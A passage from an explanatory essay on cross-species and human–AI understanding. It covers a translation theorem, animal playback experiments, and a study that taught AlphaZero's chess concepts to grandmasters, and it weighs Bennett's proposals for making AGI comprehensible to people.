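A reader can work out some Welsh words without a dictionary or a Welsh speaker by comparing Welsh sentences with their English translations. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "shark". Then *eog* is the other animal that sharks eat, the salmon, and *bennog* is the herring.

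The method fails if we remove the Welsh sentence about sharks eating sharks. The other two sentences tell us only that one animal eats a second, which eats a third. The three could be shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea. A language that expresses more facts leaves fewer such ambiguities.

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let *n* be the number of things that the English sentences are about, *r* the number that the unknown language is about, and *d* the average number of facts about each thing. Let *m* be the number of recorded sentences, and let *α* measure how far the two languages agree about the facts, from 0 for no agreement beyond chance to 1 for complete agreement. Then, apart from constant factors and with high probability, the share of sentences that the best-scoring translator gets wrong is at most

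log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

More recordings reduce only the second term. The first depends on how complex the language is and how much common ground there is. If *α* halves, the language must have four times as many facts per thing to keep the first term the same.

They also analysed a model in which the unknown language does not have to be made of words. The model relies on *common nonsense*, meaning things that neither party would ever say, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", so a translator that keeps producing nonsense is probably wrong.

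A language model could help recognise nonsense by estimating how plausible each translation is. Suppose a whale says in one paragraph that it has come back from the reef, and in the next that it saw sea turtles at the reef. If a translator changed only the first "reef" to "ocean basin", each paragraph would still sound plausible on its own. But GPT-3, an early large language model, gave the two together a probability about 10,000 times lower than it gave the correct translation.

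This theory covers eavesdroppers, so it applies directly to Bennett's scenario. It requires the two parties to agree about the world, which they might do even if their needs differ. For example, sharks eat salmon whether or not the speaker cares about sharks. But animals presumably communicate mostly about what matters to them, and a language model knows about whales only what people have written. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who speaks both whale and human language perfectly, but even she might have to translate the whales' discussion of their sonar as "(something about echolocation)".

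Goldwasser and colleagues have also so far run their tests on artificial languages rather than real whale communication, and in one set of experiments the languages could refer to at most ten things. The theorems show that the recordings contain enough information to find a good translator, but not that a computer could find it in a reasonable time. Two beings could also talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, as some of the students did when the software crossed their chats.

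### Checking a translation with the animal

In 2023 the biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi described what it would take to talk with animals, which they called the Doctor Dolittle challenge. A machine would have to use the animal's own signals instead of teaching it new ones, and do so in several contexts. The animal would have to respond as it would to another of its kind. They doubted that more powerful AI would be enough, because people choose and label the contexts from which the software learns.

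In 2016 Yovel and his colleagues trained software on about 15,000 calls from Egyptian fruit bats. It identified the caller 71% of the time and what the bats were disputing, such as food or a sleeping place, 61% of the time. But the researchers had chosen the categories of dispute. If the bats distinguish between two kinds that look the same to people, those labels would not train the software to separate them.

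A playback experiment avoids some of this difficulty because researchers, like Bob, try an interpretation and use the animal's behaviour to judge whether it was right. A good playback also tests more than whether the animal reacts. In 2018 Toshitaka Suzuki played Japanese tits their alarm call for snakes while moving a stick nearby. The birds approached the stick when it moved like a snake, but seldom when it moved in another way or when they heard a different call. The call apparently prepared them to see a snake, which a general feeling of alarm would not explain.

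Other playback experiments have tested patterns that software found first. In 2024 Michael Pardo and colleagues reported that a statistical model identified the elephant being addressed in 27.5% of calls, compared with about 8% for a control. They then played recorded calls to 17 wild elephants, which approached and called back faster when the call had originally been addressed to them. This is good evidence that elephants use something like names, although the researchers could not isolate the part of the call that serves as the name.

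In 2021, Brenda McCowan and colleagues got more than a single response from a humpback whale in Alaska. They played it a contact call, and it answered for about 20 minutes and tended to match the timing of the playbacks. They used only one call and one whale, and they could not say what the exchange meant to it. Playing a recording also takes much less understanding than composing a new message. A mechanical honeybee that Axel Michelsen and colleagues described in 1989 may be the closest thing to composing one. It performed the waggle dance, which bees use to tell one another where food is, and bees flew off in the direction the researchers had chosen. The experiment meets two of Yovel and Rechavi's requirements, but only in one context.

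In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues found that sperm whales combine rhythm, tempo and other features of their clicks into many more patterns than earlier catalogues listed, which suggests that their language might be complex enough for Goldwasser's method. In the same year, the Earth Species Project, a non-profit, introduced NatureLM-audio, a model that answers written questions about recordings and can identify some species that were not in its training data. DolphinGemma, which Google announced in 2025, predicts the next sound in a dolphin's sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. However, a model can predict or classify a sound without revealing what it is for.

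### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can look inside an artificial agent far more thoroughly than they can look inside a whale. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human experts did not have, and tried to teach those ideas to people.

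They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another network choose better moves, and if it did not already appear to be part of how people play. For each remaining pattern, they picked chess positions that showed it clearly.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these positions as puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four scored higher on the new puzzles.

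The study had only four players. If studying the solutions had made no difference, and each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. All four studied the solutions, so there was also no comparison group to show how much they would have improved with practice alone. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

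Because Schut and colleagues selected ideas that were easy to teach to another network, their result does not tell us how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Some of it may be much harder to put in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

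The grandmasters' results are still evidence against a strict reading of step 3. The players and AlphaZero had found different solutions, and the players apparently learned part of AlphaZero's. But both had the same task, with the same rules and definition of winning, so the players could work out why a move was good. We might not be able to do this with an agent whose goals we did not know.

### Bennett's remedies

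Bennett mainly proposes making the other party more like us. In 2021 he suggested giving an AGI human-like senses, limbs and compulsions and placing it in human surroundings. In 2023 he proposed simulating human feelings and training systems to form weak representations. The system would then face roughly the same task as us, which would address what he sees as the cause of the problem. This could work only for agents we build, so it would not help us communicate with whales or extraterrestrials.

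The proposal would be difficult to carry out because nobody knows how to reproduce the balance of human feelings, and a slightly wrong balance could produce the incomprehensible system that Bennett warns about. If the feelings were real, the system could also suffer. A system that understood us could still compete with us. Bennett gives the example of two dogs that co-operate in a hunt while competing for a mate. A machine with human compulsions might similarly want things that people want for themselves.

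Bennett supports the proposal with argument, not experiments, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Many pairs failed at the embodied communication game even though both players were human. Claude's programs had none of the bodily compulsions Bennett describes, but they played Hanabi well with an unfamiliar bot once someone described its conventions. Human experience may therefore help less than Bennett expects, and an explanation may help more, although Claude had also learned from human writing.

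Bennett also writes that the more intelligent party has to communicate in terms the less intelligent one can understand. Schut and colleagues did some of this for AlphaZero by choosing teachable ideas and finding clear examples. This takes effort but leaves the system's abilities intact. The hard part is checking that an explanation is accurate and not just easy to follow. In chess, players can test an idea by using it in a game.

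His last resort is to limit how an AGI forms its solutions, so that it is "on some level, cognitively impaired". He cites a 2018 paper in which Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy suggested restricting a system's memory and computing power to roughly human levels. The aim is to keep the system from finding solutions too general for people to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 proposal, because he expects weak representations to generalise best. A system with weaker representations might understand us better but be harder for us to understand.

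Limiting a system takes away some of the ability that made it worth building. If AlphaZero had been restricted to ideas people already had, it would have had nothing new to teach the grandmasters. DeepSeek's developers faced a milder version of this tradeoff when they made their model's reasoning easier to read and its performance dropped.

A less capable system is also not necessarily easier to understand. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared two ways of getting a computer to play chess like an ordinary person. They weakened Stockfish, a leading chess program, by limiting how far ahead it could search, and they trained another program, Maia, on millions of games between people. Maia predicted people's moves about half the time, more often than the weakened Stockfish did. The result suggests that limiting a program does not by itself make it think as people do, although a program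 that predicts people's moves is not necessarily one they can understand. Maia resembled people more closely because it had learned from them, an approach closer to Bennett's first remedy than to his last.
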